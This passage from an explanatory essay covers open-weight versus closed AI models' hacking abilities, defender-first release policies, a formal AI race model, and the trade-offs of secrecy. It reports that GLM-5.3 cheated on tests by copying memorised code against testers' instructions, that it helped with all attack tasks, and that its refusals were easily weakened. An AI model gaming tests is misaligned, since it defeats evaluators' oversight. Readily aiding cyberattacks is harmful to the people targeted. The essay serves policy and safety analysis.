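Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. The second test was an attack on a simulated company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025, so the gap had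 narrowed.

AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. The simulated networks also had no defenders. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't keep a long plan going.

Other groups found similar lags. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills as equal to those of a closed model from February, but its overall ability as equal to that of one from December 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus estimated the lag at 5.7 months.

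An average lag doesn't show how quickly followers can repeat a sudden jump. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate of the lag could not predict whether open-weight models would match them. In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 fell short. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on a set of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

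GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in Anthropic's tests on that benchmark, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That puts it about four months behind, but only on one test. On the broader index that Barry uses in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. When the security company Irregular tested it on longer attacks, it completed 3 of 13 scenarios. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) notes that Irregular saw closed models begin the same progression eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2.

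Meanwhile, in December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a hardened simulated network in every completed run, although nobody had planted a route for them to find. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many caveats, among them that no human defenders were watching, some Windows protections were off, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, this is the pattern Pilz and colleagues describe, in which followers reach an old capability within months, by which time the leaders have a new one.

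### Giving defenders a head start

AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get similar capabilities without the safeguards. A company can use this gap by choosing who gets its model first.

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview first to defenders under the name Project Glasswing. This is the same idea as giving safety researchers early access to new models, applied to computer security. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions on its cyber features. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a lasting version of the policy, in which both companies require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

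Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.3, chose a much shorter delay. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August, because of the model's hacking skills, the company postponed the release of the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Two weeks is little time to repair widely used software, and too short to make the controls last, since users can alter a model once they have its weights. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's tendency to refuse dangerous requests while keeping most of its normal abilities.

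If Z.ai kept to its schedule, defenders had a little under five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of a comparable open-weight model. Firefox's developers used some of that time to make the browser more secure. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), a post from May, lists flaws that the model found. One was in the table layout code, where a table with more than 65,535 rows could overflow a number stored in 16 bits. Automated testing had missed this for years. Several other flaws would help an attacker escape from the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Firefox runs a page's code, though the attacker would have to combine such a flaw with another to take over the browser.

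This is direct evidence that defenders found serious flaws during their head start, but it is less clear how many remained. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 and human researchers found several vulnerabilities in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer. Lambert (2026) reports in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that a team at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could do the same to Firefox users. We can't tell from the attack alone whether defenders had missed the flaws or had fixed them in versions that users did not yet have.

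The delay before users install a fix is a weakness of any defender-first policy, because publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. Anthropic gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 the public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. The model turned them into a working exploit for $20.40, with eight hours of work and 20 minutes of human attention. So the defenders' head start must last until people have updated their software, not just until defenders have found the flaws.

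Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that the head start made much difference. In early autumn, more than a month after the weights of GLM-5.3 were released, he saw little public evidence of new harm. He concluded the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but that existing trends would have sped up rather than the risk changing suddenly.

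This inference is uncertain because GLM-5.3 reached the public after defenders had been working for months with a model about as good. Few attacks in September may mean that such models are not very dangerous, or that defenders had already fixed many of the vulnerabilities attackers would have used. To know what would have happened in April, we would need to see attackers and defenders get such a model at the same time.

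The quiet ended in October, when reports of critical flaws in widely used software surged. Some people called the surge "Black October". The crypto exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions. Lambert still largely stands by his view, but says he is nervous about it and now thinks "fine" was the wrong word. He takes a report that security teams were under strain as a sign that people were fixing the software, which is plausible because defenders find flaws too. The timing alone doesn't show that GLM-5.3 caused the surge.

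A single company also can't guarantee defenders a head start. According to Epoch AI's data, developers could use GPT-5.5 from 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. OpenAI's public models have safeguards that open-weight models lack, so the release was far from giving everyone the capability. But if any rival had published the weights of a model that good, Anthropic's restrictions would have achieved little.

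### Knowing how close a rival is

How careful the leader is can also depend on who has an idea. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest $c-s$ wins. The winner's AI then causes a catastrophe with probability $1-s$.

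A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, $1-e$ if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a catastrophe. The number $e$ is called enmity. When $e$ is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a catastrophe.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the other team can win only by reducing its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$, and would then expect a payoff of about $s-\Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it expects $(1-e)s$. It prefers to cut safety and win whenever

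$$s>\frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

To stay ahead, the leader therefore has to keep its safety level at or below $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead. With $e=1$, a lead of 0.6 leaves a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe, and a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70 per cent chance. An idea that leaks from the leader to its rival can increase the danger even if the leader still wins, because a smaller lead means it has to be less careful.

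Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that more information tends to make the race more dangerous. Their equations give these chances of a catastrophe for two teams:

| Range of capability $\mu$ | Enmity $e$ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. But a real laboratory knows a good deal about its own models, so the realistic comparison is between the last two columns, where secrecy is not always safer. Learning about the rival raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent when capability varies widely and enmity is high, but lowers it from 78 to 67 per cent when the teams are closely matched and less hostile. A team that can see it is well ahead can be careful, whereas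 one that can't see its rival may fear that the rival is close behind.

Adding teams can also raise the risk. If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, each of $n$ teams chooses a safety level of $\mu/(ne)$, up to a maximum of 1. With $\mu=2$ and $e=1$, there is no risk of a catastrophe with two teams, but a 50 per cent chance with four. This is a formal version of Habryka's worry about the companies that ChatGPT drew into the race.

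The model describes a single race with one winner, and teams can't make agreements or check each other's safety. Real companies could use information about a rival to do both. A laboratory that could verify its rival was not cutting corners on safety would have less reason to do so itself. Disclosing safety measures may therefore have a different effect from disclosing capabilities. Gan points to two racing models from 2026, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and by Fudenberg and Koh, that also let rivals respond to each other. Gan's own model uses the twelve-month limit on delay in place of the rival's choices.

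The AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and estimates that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up can take longer than the length of the lead because the rival progresses more slowly. If the rival needs a year to cover what the leader did in six months, it is moving at half the leader's speed.

A leader can use this year to pause and do safety research, but only if its ideas don't spread in the meantime. In the worked example, a leader that stopped for 12 months would start again three months before the follower arrived. If the idea were published, the follower would arrive four months before the pause ended. A leader may therefore need to keep capability ideas private to slow down safely. Pilz and colleagues say the gap could narrow if leading developers put safety ahead of capability.

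### What secrecy costs

A leader that keeps everything secret withholds some knowledge that would make its followers safer. If it finds a safety technique three months before the dangerous capability and tells nobody, a follower may develop the capability without ever having the technique. Each actor has its own order of discoveries, and publishing a safety technique early can improve the order for all of them.

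Recent open-weight models show why this is a practical concern. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, and it repeatedly copied code from memory to get the right answers, even when testers forbade it. The developers of these models have largely matched the capabilities of closed models from a few months before, but not their safeguards.

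Publishing safety techniques would only partly solve this. Some of the leading companies' protections, such as monitoring users and banning accounts, work only if the company controls access. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that no laboratory can enforce a guardrail once the weights are public. Safety training that users can't easily undo would be more valuable to share, but so far users have often been able to undo safety training. Sharing a dual-use technique like RLHF would also help the follower catch up.

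Secrecy also makes outside safety research harder, because some studies require a model's weights. AISI says that part of its own Model Transparency team's work does. Open models also help defenders, who can run them without sending data to anyone, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on them not to change. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 in its own defence, according to The Next Web. Open models can be cheaper, too. In AISI's tests, a long run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

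Outsiders may also find dangers that a company has missed. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers won't always discover everything their models can do, and that some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only after many people have access. If so, the developer of a secret model might be using it without knowing that it has a capability that needs restricting. Secrecy about research methods also makes outside checking harder. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment left rivals with less to copy, but also left other researchers with less evidence for checking the assessment's conclusions.

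The most basic objection to secrecy concerns who gains power. When a discovery first makes a new capability possible, Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to face little or no competition until cheaper training lets others develop it too. Keeping the discovery secret lengthens that period. Bostrom was fairly unconcerned about such advantages in his 2002 paper. He thought developments that help attack and defence equally were neutral for security, unless countries "we identify as responsible" made them, in which case their technological lead was a benefit. But people disagree about which countries, or companies, are responsible. Nielsen adds that even a neutral development shifts power within a society towards those who build and control technology.

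In the race model, a larger lead makes a catastrophe less likely, but the model doesn't cover what the winner does with its power. People who mainly fear an accident will want the leader to keep its advantage, while those who fear that a company or government will abuse the technology may prefer several competitors of similar strength, even at a higher risk of accidents.

Pilz and colleagues recommend a compromise they call structured access. Companies would let responsible researchers study a model's weights under controlled conditions, and governments would set up ways for developers to report dangerous capabilities to them early. This gives outsiders some ability to check the leader without giving everyone the capability. But the company or the government still decides who counts as responsible, so the compromise only partly answers the worry about power.

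Limiting access to a model keeps more options open than publishing its weights. A company that gives a hundred researchers access can later extend it to everyone, or withdraw it if the model proves more dangerous than expected. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and it can no longer withdraw access.
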